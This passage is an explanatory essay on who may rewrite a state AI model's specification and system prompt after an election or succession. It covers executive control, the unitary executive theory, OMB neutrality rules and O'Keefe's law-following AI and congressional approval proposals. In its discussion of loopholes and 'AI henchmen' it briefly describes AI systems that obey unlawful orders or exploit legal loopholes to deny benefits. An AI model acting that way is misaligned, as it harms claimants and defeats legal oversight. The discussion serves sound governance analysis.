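# Rewriting a government AI's specification after a change of government

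## What a government AI's specification is and what an election can change

Governments use language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, to answer the public's questions and help officials with their work. A state model is any AI model that does government work, whether the state built it or rents it from a company. Its specification, which some developers call a constitution, is the document that sets out how it should behave and whose instructions it should follow. When an election or a succession brings in new leaders, the models stay in service, and somebody has to decide whether the new leaders may rewrite the specification and the other instructions that shape what the models do.

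An imaginary benefits agency has an assistant that answers claimants by phone and online. A new government takes office, having promised to abolish a housing supplement. That day, a claimant asks whether she can still apply. The old law is still in force, so the right answer is yes. Within days, a minister may want the assistant to add that the supplement will soon end, steer claimants towards a work programme, or describe the abolition as a rescue of the public finances. Where each change is made determines who can make it and how fast it takes effect.

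Government agencies already run assistants of this sort. KFF Health News reported that John McGing called the US Social Security Administration with a specific question about overpayments to his son and got generic replies from an AI phone bot. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 17 of the agency's reported AI uses, or 52%, support service delivery and benefits processing. The best documented example is the UK's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services in the official GOV.UK app.

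### The five layers

A state model's conduct depends on five layers: law and policy, contract, specification, weights, and system prompt.

Legislatures and ministers control law and policy, and a change in benefit rules reaches the assistant through published guidance. GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers only from pages on GOV.UK, and its search index takes in each page when officials publish or update it, according to *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's October 2025 public record of how the tool works. A government that ends a housing supplement and rewrites the page therefore changes the assistant's answer without changing the model.

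Other rules in this layer govern the use of AI itself. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes them for federal agencies, and the second Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's memorandum with its own in 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two. Both require impact assessments, testing before deployment and human oversight where a model's output is a principal basis for a consequential decision. The Trump memorandum dropped the right to opt out and the duty to give public notice in plain language, but kept appeals. A claimant might therefore see the same AI output under either memorandum but have fewer ways to avoid relying on the AI under the later one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those with a higher-risk label under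 Biden kept one under Trump, while agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

The agency and the company agree the contract together, and its strongest effect comes from replacing one model with another. GOV.UK Chat first used the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The team can also upgrade to new models as they appear, as it explained in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Switching to another developer's model changes both the specification and the weights, so the assistant's tone and its judgement in awkward cases can shift even if the agency's instructions stay the same. A government can also use contracts to impose conditions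 on suppliers, as the federal "unbiased AI" rules do, and a supplier can try to use them to impose conditions on a government. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court in 2026 after the department designated the company a supply chain risk. O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) links the dispute to the question of what "any lawful use" clauses permit and who decides.

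The developer writes the specification, usually for all its customers at once. O'Keefe says these documents contain both bright-line rules, such as a ban on serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and descriptions of good character that would be hard to turn into legal requirements. Character matters most to the benefits assistant when the guidance doesn't cover a situation, such as when a claimant asks whether the cut is fair or an official tells the assistant not to mention the right of appeal. Editing the specification does not by itself change a model already in service. The developer has to train a model on the new text or include the text in its prompt.

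A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Its manner comes mostly from post-training, the stage in which the developer shapes its conduct after it has learned from a large body of text. *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for the British tool, states that Anthropic trains the model separately and that a copy runs in Amazon cloud accounts controlled by the government. The government decides where the weights run and who sees the questions, while Anthropic decides what the weights contain. A change to the weights can affect any answer, even on matters that no instruction mentions. The government's team asks the model to ignore its training data and use only GOV.UK content, which narrows the facts it draws on, but the model still relies on its training to interpret a question and choose its words.

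The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of each conversation. Changing it requires no training and takes effect from the next conversation. The government's own staff write the system prompt for GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how they revised it repeatedly, with clear instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, and built filters that block unsuitable questions and check draft answers. The Service is part of a government department and runs the tool "on behalf of the Crown", so of the model's own settings, the system prompt is the easiest for a new minister to change. The team tests its changes against six criteria: groundedness in GOV.UK content, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. The criteria do not include party neutrality, and a slogan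 already on a GOV.UK page would pass the groundedness test.

### Rented models, state-built models and the size of the field

If the model is rented, a new government directly controls the first and last layers, negotiates the contract, and depends on a company for the specification and the weights. The state controls all five layers of a model it built itself, so a new government could in principle order new training just as it orders new guidance.

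Governments commonly rent models from companies, as the UK does for GOV.UK Chat. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the US agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, broadly the large ones, had deployed at least one major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. South Korea is moving some of the work in-house. Its science ministry has set up a team of young officials, AI Sapiens, to build AI agents for administrative work and rely less on outside providers. The team's first tool searches for AI news and analyses it for other agencies each morning. But a tool that a government builds itself may still run on a company's weights, in which case the specification remains the company's.

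The best public measure of how widely the US government uses AI is its official inventory, the latest edition of which OMB published in April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that it lists 3,611 uses, and that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that they can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for a citizen.

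The total covers AI of every kind, much of which has no language model or specification, and about 9% of the entries are uses that agencies have retired. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies put ordinary commercial products in a separate, consolidated report, so a commercial chatbot used by thousands of employees may not appear as an individual use. The list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, and its chief AI officer later spoke of 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

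Growth is even harder to interpret. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105% in a year, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop reports a rise of nearly 70%, which is consistent with the 2,133 uses that its *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives for the completed 2024 inventory. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting. A single entry can also have many users, so a few lines in one system prompt can reach many officials at once. The Department of Veterans Affairs' internal assistant, VA GPT, has more than 95,000 users, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026).

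### Three kinds of turnover

Turnover means any change in who leads the government. The familiar kind follows an election won by another party, as in the United States in January 2025. The new president's first act on AI was to revoke his predecessor's 2023 executive order, though his officials kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. A government that takes office this way can say that voters chose it over the people who wrote the old rules.

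A governing party can also change its leader between elections. Keir Starmer resigned as leader of Britain's Labour Party on June 22, 2026, and Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister on July 20 without a general election (WKYU, *Keir Starmer resigns, Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, 2026). Policy can still change sharply. Burnham has said he will scrap Starmer's plans for digital identity cards, and once officials rewrite the GOV.UK pages on the subject, GOV.UK Chat's answers will change too. It is less clear whether such a leader has the same claim to rewrite a specification as one who has just won an election. The question comes up often, as Burnham is Britain's seventh prime minister in a decade.

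In some countries, power passes without competitive elections, at a party congress or on the death of a ruler. The successor has no vote to cite as a mandate and has less reason to accept limits on the AI. Parties that expect to lose office some day have an interest in a neutral assistant because their rivals will inherit it, but a ruling party with no rivals has no such incentive.

### New policy and a partisan tool

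A new government has a right to set new policy, but not to a tool that serves its party. Most people would accept this distinction, and the dispute over rewrites rests on it. A politicized rewrite is a change meant to favour the governing party or leader, while an ordinary change carries out lawful policy. The two are hard to tell apart because the text seldom shows the purpose of a change.

Officials blurred this line before any model was involved. In July 2025 the US Social Security Administration emailed tens of millions of people about President Trump's budget law. The agency wrote in its blog post, *Social Security Applauds Passage of Legislation Providing Historic Tax Relief for Seniors* (2025), that it was "celebrating the passage of the One Big, Beautiful Bill". Axios, in *That Social Security email about the "big, beautiful bill," explained* (2025), called such an overtly political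 message unusual for the agency. The agency could argue that beneficiaries needed to know about a law that affected their taxes, but Gleckman, in *Correcting the Social Security Administration About The Big Budget Bill*, judged both of its main claims untrue: that the law eliminated taxes on benefits for 90% of recipients, and that it protected Social Security.

Suppose the imaginary agency's new minister proposes two edits to the assistant's system prompt. The first reads: "Answer from current guidance only. Do not discuss earlier rates or rules." The second reads: "If a claimant asks about the reform, explain that it lets working families keep more of what they earn."

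The edit about current guidance looks routine because out-of-date rates mislead claimants, and GOV.UK Chat already works under a similar restriction. But if the government has just cut the rate, the edit also stops the assistant from telling anyone that the payment used to be higher. A claimant whom the agency underpaid last year needs the old figure to notice the mistake. The claim in the edit about working families may be true even though it sounds like a slogan. It may also restate the purpose that the legislature wrote into the law, and officials explain such purposes to the public all the time. Even the name of a law can contain praise, as the American one does.

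A rough check is whether the agency would keep the sentence if the other party held office. The housekeeping edit passes and the slogan probably fails, although the housekeeping edit could do claimants more harm. Somebody therefore has to judge each change using more than its wording, including some knowledge of why it was wanted and how it affects the AI's answers.

There are four main options for who decides on changes to the specification. The new executive could decide, since it runs the departments that use the model and answers to voters for them. The legislature could approve changes, which would extend O'Keefe's proposal that Congress approve AI systems before the executive deploys them in its most abuse-prone functions. A body outside party control could act as custodian, holding the specification and ruling on changes to it. Or the developer could keep the core of the specification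 the same for every government and let each one set policy within it.

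## The view that the newly elected executive should decide

The simplest view is that the government that has just won office may rewrite a state model's specification. Supporters of this view argue that voters chose this government over its rivals, that officials work to carry out its lawful policy, and that a model doing officials' work should take the same direction. If the model keeps following the last government's priorities, they say, voters who asked for a change get only part of it.

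Suppose the previous government told the imaginary benefits agency's assistant to help every eligible person claim as much as possible. The new government campaigned on moving claimants into work. The legislature has abolished the housing supplement, and the assistant has stopped offering it. But the assistant still opens each call with a list of other payments and leaves the work programme until last. This is legal, but a minister who can't change the order of that list is running her department on her opponents' priorities. The assistant may talk to more claimants in a day than her officials do in a month.

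Voters can fairly hold the minister responsible for what the assistant tells people only if she controls it. If an outside board wrote the instructions, she could blame the board for a bad answer, and the board could say it had followed its rules. In its strongest form, the view covers only lawful policy, so it does not allow her to have the assistant campaign for her party or turn away people who still qualify for a payment.

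A leader who takes over between elections, as Andy Burnham did in Britain, can use the argument about blame, because voters can remove him at the next election. Until then, he has a weaker claim to speak for them, particularly if he drops something his party promised.

### The unitary executive theory

In the United States, the constitutional form of this view is the unitary executive theory. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, and supporters infer that the president must control everyone who uses that power. Most of the legal fights have been about firing, since a president who can dismiss officials can usually direct them.

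The argument goes back to 1789, when the first Congress debated whether the president alone could remove the heads of departments. James Madison said the president must have that power, because only then would every officer depend on the president, and the president on the public. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court agreed and struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president fired a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it made a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the justices ruled that Congress could protect commissioners from removal because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection.

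The Court later narrowed the exception. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) it rejected a double layer of job protection inside one agency, and in *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected protection for the sole head of the consumer finance bureau. Ballotpedia lists a similar 2021 ruling, *Collins v. Yellen*, on the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) then removed most of the remaining limits on the president's power to fire the leaders of independent agencies. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the grounds for dismissal that the law allowed. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the law's protection was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.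 Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on accountability, reasoning that officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people. He also rejected the hope that independence produces neutral expertise, writing that agencies outside the president's control often fall under Congress's influence instead.

Roberts left some questions open, including the status of the Federal Reserve, of judges on specialist bodies such as the Tax Court, and of offices that hold no executive power. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in her job while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that 5–4 ruling as narrow and based on the wording of the Federal Reserve Act.

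Neither case was about AI, but both are relevant to the people who write a specification. Anyone who sets binding instructions for the models that federal agencies use would probably be exercising executive power, so Congress would struggle to give the job to people whom the president can't dismiss. Congress can still pass laws about what agencies do, and even a president who controls every official has to carry those laws out.

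### Executive Order 14319 and the memorandum that applies it

The second Trump administration has already used executive authority to set terms for how government models behave, without needing a vote in Congress. On July 23, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Less than five months later, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply them in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

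The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Users can therefore get a partisan argument by asking for one. On a natural reading, developers can also build in a partisan judgement if users can easily see it.

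These rules are aimed at companies. If the imaginary minister adds her line about working families to the assistant's system prompt, the assistant is arguably no longer a neutral tool, but its developer has done nothing wrong. An employee could report the answer, but Vought set no penalty for an agency that causes the slant itself.

The memorandum covers any language model that a federal agency buys, whatever its use, but exempts national security systems. An agency that builds its own model must consider whether to apply the same requirements. Vought also expects it to document how it trained and tested the model and what it does with users' feedback. Agencies need only make their own checks before using a model under a free open-source licence.

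When an agency invites bids, it must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- The acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out what customers may and may not do with the model.
- Model, system or data cards, which summarize the training, the known risks and the test scores.
- Guides and tutorials for users.
- A way for users to send feedback about answers that break the two principles.

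An agency can ask for more information if the planned use requires it, and Vought suggests that public-facing models may require it. The agency can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, the developer's own system prompts, content filters, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, whether the developer changed the model to satisfy another government's rules, and whether a reseller has altered it since.

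Agencies should avoid forcing vendors to hand over model weights where they can. Vought treats weights as sensitive technical data and tells agencies to request enough documentation to judge how the vendor manages risk. An agency loses little by this, because a contracting officer can't tell from the weights whether a model favours one party. But the executive is then setting terms for the behaviour of rented models without holding the weights, which shape most of that behaviour. Its leverage is money, because contracts must make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

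Users can report an answer that breaks the principles through the vendor's feedback channel, which can be as basic as a general inbox. Each agency also had to update its procurement policies by March 11, 2026, and include a process for its own users of language models to report violations. A claimant who noticed a slanted answer would probably have to write to the vendor.

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the company is the wrong recipient because it has an interest in the outcome and decides whether to change anything. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she supports the aim of neutral government AI but objects that vendors evaluate themselves. They choose how much detail to put in their model cards and report their own scores on benchmarks that often come from the industry and that companies can tune their models to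 pass. She notes that an April 2025 OMB memorandum on buying AI called for independent evaluation, while this one does not.

She also criticizes the memorandum's treatment of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend these only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. Most of the large developers already had contracts when the memorandum came out. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok model at $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organization told OMB that Grok violated the president's order, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust death toll. The administration continued to expand Grok's use.

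Hickok's group was a party to that complaint. The government's version of Grok may also behave differently from the public one, and outsiders can't check because the government doesn't publish its test results. The episode shows a weakness in leaving neutrality to the executive alone, since an administration that both writes and enforces the rule can apply it more strictly to one vendor than to another.

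Hickok was treating the memorandum as the operative rule in March 2026, but it expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its date, unless the director of OMB decides otherwise. That is 13 months before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, so the next president may find no guidance to repeal. The executive order would normally stand until a president revoked it, and terms that agencies have already written into contracts would not end with the memorandum. People who think each government should set its own rules have reason to favor an expiry date, though here the executive that set the date can also extend it.

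### A model trained on the president's preferences

A president who can fire officials and set contract terms still can't control most of the daily decisions made by the executive branch's nearly 3 million employees, because few of those decisions reach the White House. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a University of Minnesota law professor who used to work in the Justice Department, argues that AI could remove this practical limit. His lecture describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four expand what a president can do, through emergency powers, automated law enforcement, mass persuasion and secret national security systems. The fifth concerns control over how the rest of the government makes decisions.

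Developers would first train a model on the president's speeches, orders, policy statements and social media posts until it could predict what he would want. Rozenshtein calls the result "TrumpGPT". Officials across the executive branch would check their memos and recommendations with it. A president has time to form views on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on matters he had never thought about, such as a wetlands permit or an organic food label. White House staff would periodically show him a sample of its decisions and use his reactions to correct it.

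Modelling one person's preferences goes well beyond rewriting a specification, because it leaves no text that a court or a journalist could compare with the law and with earlier versions. After an election, the new president's staff would retrain the model on a different set of speeches instead of revising clauses.

Rozenshtein presents all this as a danger, calling perfect presidential control "a recipe for autocracy" once technology makes it achievable. The Supreme Court has reasoned that the president should control the executive branch because he and the vice president are the only officials elected by the whole nation. If that is right, Rozenshtein says, it is hard to object to a machine that applies the president's wishes to millions of decisions. He considers this conclusion absurd and thinks it counts against the theory.

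His evidence that this has begun is thin. He says that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. He was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith recorded in December 2025, where he said he knew of the project only from press reports and couldn't say how far it had got. Sorting emails is also much easier than predicting a president's view of a new problem.

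Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model to do that reliably. He asked whether a model could have predicted if Trump wanted a second strike on a suspected smuggling boat in September 2025. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that a model would help least with such prominent decisions. But he said it would only have to do better than the existing chain of subordinates, and that its best chance was in routine work such as asylum applications. It would already be fairly easy to have a model score every application, and to tune it towards refusal under one president and approval under another. The same method would work on benefit claims.

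### A single adviser in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli expects the larger change to come from one model that advises the president directly. Unlike TrumpGPT, which would push the president's views down through the agencies, his Presidential Model would gather information from them. The president would use a central interface connected to separate AI agents for each department, or for tasks such as briefings and legal analysis. Each agent would be connected to its own classified and unclassified data.

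DiNapoli thinks such a model is inevitable because company executives and the president's own staff already use AI, and a president without it would fall behind them. It would also face few legal limits, since most restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. He lists some limits that would remain, such as the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, possibly a constitutional duty to use independent judgement, and the Presidential Records Act, which matters most when a president leaves office.

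Under the Presidential Records Act, the public owns a president's official records, and the National Archives takes custody of them at the end of the term. DiNapoli counts the model's training data, the president's inputs and the model's outputs as records, and thinks the Act may cover some of them. He suggests that Congress could make funding for the model conditional on saving its prompts, outputs and logs. Some of that material would also raise questions of executive privilege, which lets presidents keep certain advice confidential.

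He leaves open what should happen to the weights. If developers trained the model on the president's questions and reactions, the weights would contain traces of confidential discussions. Nobody can reliably remove one conversation from the weights the way an archivist can withhold one page from a file. A successor who kept using the model would be taking advice from a system built around a predecessor, perhaps a defeated opponent, and might be able to extract what that predecessor had discussed. Deleting the model would destroy evidence of how it had influenced decisions.

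The safest arrangement would probably be to archive a sealed copy of the weights with the logs and start the new president on a fresh model. Developers could make this easier by keeping the president's material in separate data stores and standing instructions, and never training it into the weights. Staff could then archive those files and hand over the rest. DiNapoli's design would allow this separation, since he proposes separate data indexes for different agents.

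### When the other side inherits the power

The main objection to executive control is that it passes to whoever wins next. In his conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein suggested that supporters imagine the same power in the hands of "the other guy". He said people now tend to hate the opposing party more than they like their own, so both sides should worry about a technology that strengthens every president. The same objection applies to the neutrality order. A later president could keep both principles word for word, reinterpret "ideological dogmas", and threaten different companies with termination.

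Supporters of strong presidential control generally accept that it will change hands. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal that approved of the ruling, stressed that it gives the power of removal to any president. Such a rule is at least even-handed between parties that alternate in office. But that depends on elections staying fair, and a government that can slant what public assistants tell voters has one more way to skew elections.

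The second part of the objection concerns officials, who slow a new government down by asking for legal advice, raising objections and sometimes refusing. Rozenshtein asks whether this friction is "a feature, not a bug" that protects the country from tyranny. In her dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Constitution also values continuity, stability and impartial administration, and that early Americans feared an unlimited removal power would turn officers into the president's tools. Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that a president who controls every agency could coordinate them against a business that had fallen out of favour. Slaughter herself said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal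 Power*.

Models would reduce this friction further. A minister who wants thousands of officials to stop mentioning the right of appeal must tell them, and any of them can object or talk to a reporter. If an assistant does the work, a few people can make the change in its system prompt.

Goldsmith replies that the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't. Friction also blocks policies that voters chose and the law allows. In 1952 President Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein himself acknowledges that civil servants can delay instructions or misread them. An official who delays a lawful benefit cut is using the same power as one who delays an unlawful order, and voters didn't give officials that power.

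Sotomayor disputed how much agency independence had prevented changes in policy. She pointed out that the FTC's priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, even though its commissioners had protection from removal throughout. Her example suggests that a government can change an agency's direction without complete control of it, but provides less evidence about how long the change takes or how much of a programme is lost in the process.

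The reply is most convincing for ordinary policy. If the law has changed and the minister wants the assistant to mention the work programme first, officials have no good reason to delay the change. The reply does much less to justify an instruction to conceal appeal rights, because voters could approve the policy without approving the concealment. Goldsmith tried to address this worry by assuming that the law constrains the AI, and asked why an elected president's control over it should then count as dictatorship. Rozenshtein answered that the assumption was "doing a lot of work". He said that researchers don't yet know how to build a model that reliably refuses unlawful instructions, and that it is unclear whether Congress has the constitutional power or the political will to require one.

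## The view that the legislature should approve changes

A legislature can limit what a new government does with the models it inherits by passing laws that the models must obey, or by requiring a vote before the government uses or alters them. Cullen O'Keefe, who spent more than four years in policy and legal jobs at OpenAI and now directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued for both. He proposed the vote after accepting that obedience to the law would not cover enough.

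### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require developers to build AI agents that refuse to act illegally, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An AI agent can answer questions and also carry out tasks on a computer, such as filing a form or issuing an order. A law-following agent would be loyal to the officials it works for, but only within the law, including core constitutional and criminal law. It would have legal duties without being a legal person, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation.

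The proposal calls the alternative an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble. Officials have a strong reason to refuse illegal orders because they can go to prison for breaking the law. A model has no such reason unless its developer builds one in.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the lack of medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because the statute covers only a "person". The medical staff would have a defence because the agent deceived them. In a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner would get nothing.

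Older schemes for law-abiding machines relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and look up amendments, so a law-following agent could adapt when the legislature changed the law, without anyone rewriting its specification. The imaginary benefits assistant would stop offering the housing supplement on the day the abolition took effect. It would also refuse an order from a minister of any party to turn away people who still qualified.

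It matters who tells the model what the law is. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal opinions to the executive branch, and each president chooses who leads it. In their research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether the office needs reform to stop biased opinions from clearing harmful uses of AI. A model that relied on the office's opinions would adopt each new president's reading of the statutes.

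Laws written for people may also work poorly for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives two reasons. Some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale, and much of the law depends on intent, which is hard to apply to a model.

As O'Keefe concedes, even an AI that obeyed the law perfectly could exploit loopholes. The law will always have them, clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and using one is lawful by definition. A benefits model told to cut spending could book every review interview for the earliest date the rules allow, so that more claimants miss theirs and lose their payments. A minister could truthfully say that the model had followed the law.

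### The approval scheme

In May 2026, while Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was still in court, O'Keefe proposed that Congress vote on individual AI systems. Congress would first list the government functions where AI most threatens the constitutional order and courts are least able to repair the damage. He calls these Protected Use Cases, and his candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.

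Congress would then ban AI from these functions by default, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bars the regular army from enforcing domestic law without express permission. It would exempt kinds of AI that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow systems built for one task. It would also exempt testing and development, because agencies need something specific to show Congress.

A president who wanted to use AI in a protected function would send Congress a detailed report on that one system. The report would cover its underlying models, safeguards and test results, who may operate it, and for what purposes. The agency would have briefed the relevant committees during development and asked which tests they wanted. After negotiation, Congress would pass an ordinary law that lifts the ban for that system alone.

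The law could also specify in advance which later changes need new approval. O'Keefe would let agencies maintain the system, improve its interface and strengthen its security without going back to Congress, but would forbid them to adapt it for new and riskier uses. Congress could approve a small deployment and enlarge it as confidence grew. For the riskiest systems, it could add an expiry date, require frequent reports, and provide that a breach of any safeguard cancels the whole approval. Employees who wilfully used an unapproved system, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

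Few members of Congress could judge such a report unaided, so O'Keefe wants a Congressional AI Research Office. Each party would have its own staff, with more money for the majority and protections for the minority. Some shared nonpartisan staff would do the less political work. The office's staff would check the executive's test results, perhaps run tests of their own, and let members try out prototypes. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on the executive's own testing bodies for this, because Congress is meant to check the executive.

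O'Keefe's scheme would not cover much of the government, and it would probably exclude the benefits assistant because telling claimants about a payment is not on his list. A minister could still put a slogan in the assistant's system prompt without a vote in the legislature, though a model that investigated claimants for fraud might need such a vote.

The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision doesn't rule out the scheme, because it concerned the president's power over officials, while O'Keefe would have Congress control the tools those officials use. But the O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter agenda lists as open questions how far Congress can shape executive AI by attaching conditions to its purchase, and whether Congress should approve individual systems at all.

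### Vetting a model like a cabinet nominee

The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm the most senior officials in the executive branch. O'Keefe thinks it made sense to confirm only these officials, because the Senate would have little time for anything else if it vetted every employee, and one bad employee can do only limited harm. That reasoning fails if a few AI systems do nearly all the work of a department, because their design would then matter at least as much as the choice of secretary.

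The comparison with confirmation also explains why he wants a vote on each system as well as general rules. Congress can't sensibly turn a specification's account of good character into a statute, but senators already assess character at confirmation hearings by looking at what nominees have done and how they are likely to behave. They could study a model's test results in the same way and reject it for a reason nobody had thought to write into law. O'Keefe similarly argues that testing involves so many judgement calls that Congress would find it easier to assess claims about one system than to prescribe the right tests for all of them.

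A model is easier to vet than a person in one respect, because staff could test it on thousands of invented cases, including questionable orders from a president. Nobody can do that with a prospective attorney general. But a model may behave differently in use than it did in tests, and anyone who can edit its system prompt can change how it behaves after the vote.

The comparison works less well after an election. Cabinet secretaries normally leave with the president who chose them, and the next president nominates others. An approved system would stay, as if the new president had to keep the last one's attorney general. The new president could switch the system off but couldn't install another until both chambers had passed a bill, whereas confirming a secretary takes only the Senate.

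### When a new president inherits an approved system

Suppose Congress has approved a system that searches government records for financial crime and recommends cases to prosecutors. The law approving it names the model, the databases and three offences: tax evasion, fraud by government contractors and benefit fraud. It lets the Justice Department fix faults and improve security. It forbids adding databases or offences, and requires a prosecutor to approve every case.

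The president who proposed the system had it concentrate on tax evasion. Her successor campaigned against benefit fraud and wants the system to put that first. He also has other changes in mind.

| Proposed change | Does it need a vote? |
|---|---|
| Fix a security flaw or redesign the screen | No |
| Put benefit fraud ahead of tax evasion | Only if the approval law fixes the order |
| Add immigration offences or a new database | Yes |
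| Switch to another company's model | Yes, unless the law allows replacements |
| Drop the prosecutor's sign-off | Yes, and dropping it without a vote could cancel the approval |

Enforcement priorities are the change the new president cares about most and the hardest to classify, and O'Keefe doesn't say where they belong. If Congress fixed their order, the last president's priorities would continue into the new president's term, although voters had just chosen the new president's. If Congress left the order open, he could change it in an afternoon by editing the system prompt, and could put tax evasion so low that the system never got to it. A sensible law would probably let him set the order, make him publish it, and forbid instructions that single out people by name or party.

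A new administration may not have much choice about switching models, because companies retire old ones. Unless the law provided for upgrades, Congress would have to vote on each replacement.

If the two parties each hold one chamber and can't agree on a new approval, the existing one remains in force. The president can use his predecessor's system on its old terms, or turn it off and assign human investigators to benefit fraud. Using investigators lets him carry out his own policy at a higher cost, provided the department still employs enough of them, which it might not after years of automation.

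A sunset clause changes the effect of deadlock. If the approval expires six months into the new term and Congress can't agree on another, the department loses the system entirely, even if both parties would rather have kept the old version. This gives the opposition leverage and the president a reason to compromise. Congress could set the expiry date soon after each inauguration so that every new president and Congress had to review the system.

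The president might also make a forbidden change without asking Congress. The employee who made the edit would face the penalties, but the prosecutors work for the president who ordered it. A later administration could still prosecute, unless the president had already issued a pardon. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues list fear of prosecution under a later president as one reason officials resist unlawful orders today. They also ask whether developers could build government systems that send live updates to congressional committees, comply automatically with subpoenas, or report wrongdoing to Congress. Any of these features would make an unauthorized edit harder to hide.

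### Procedures that bind the next government

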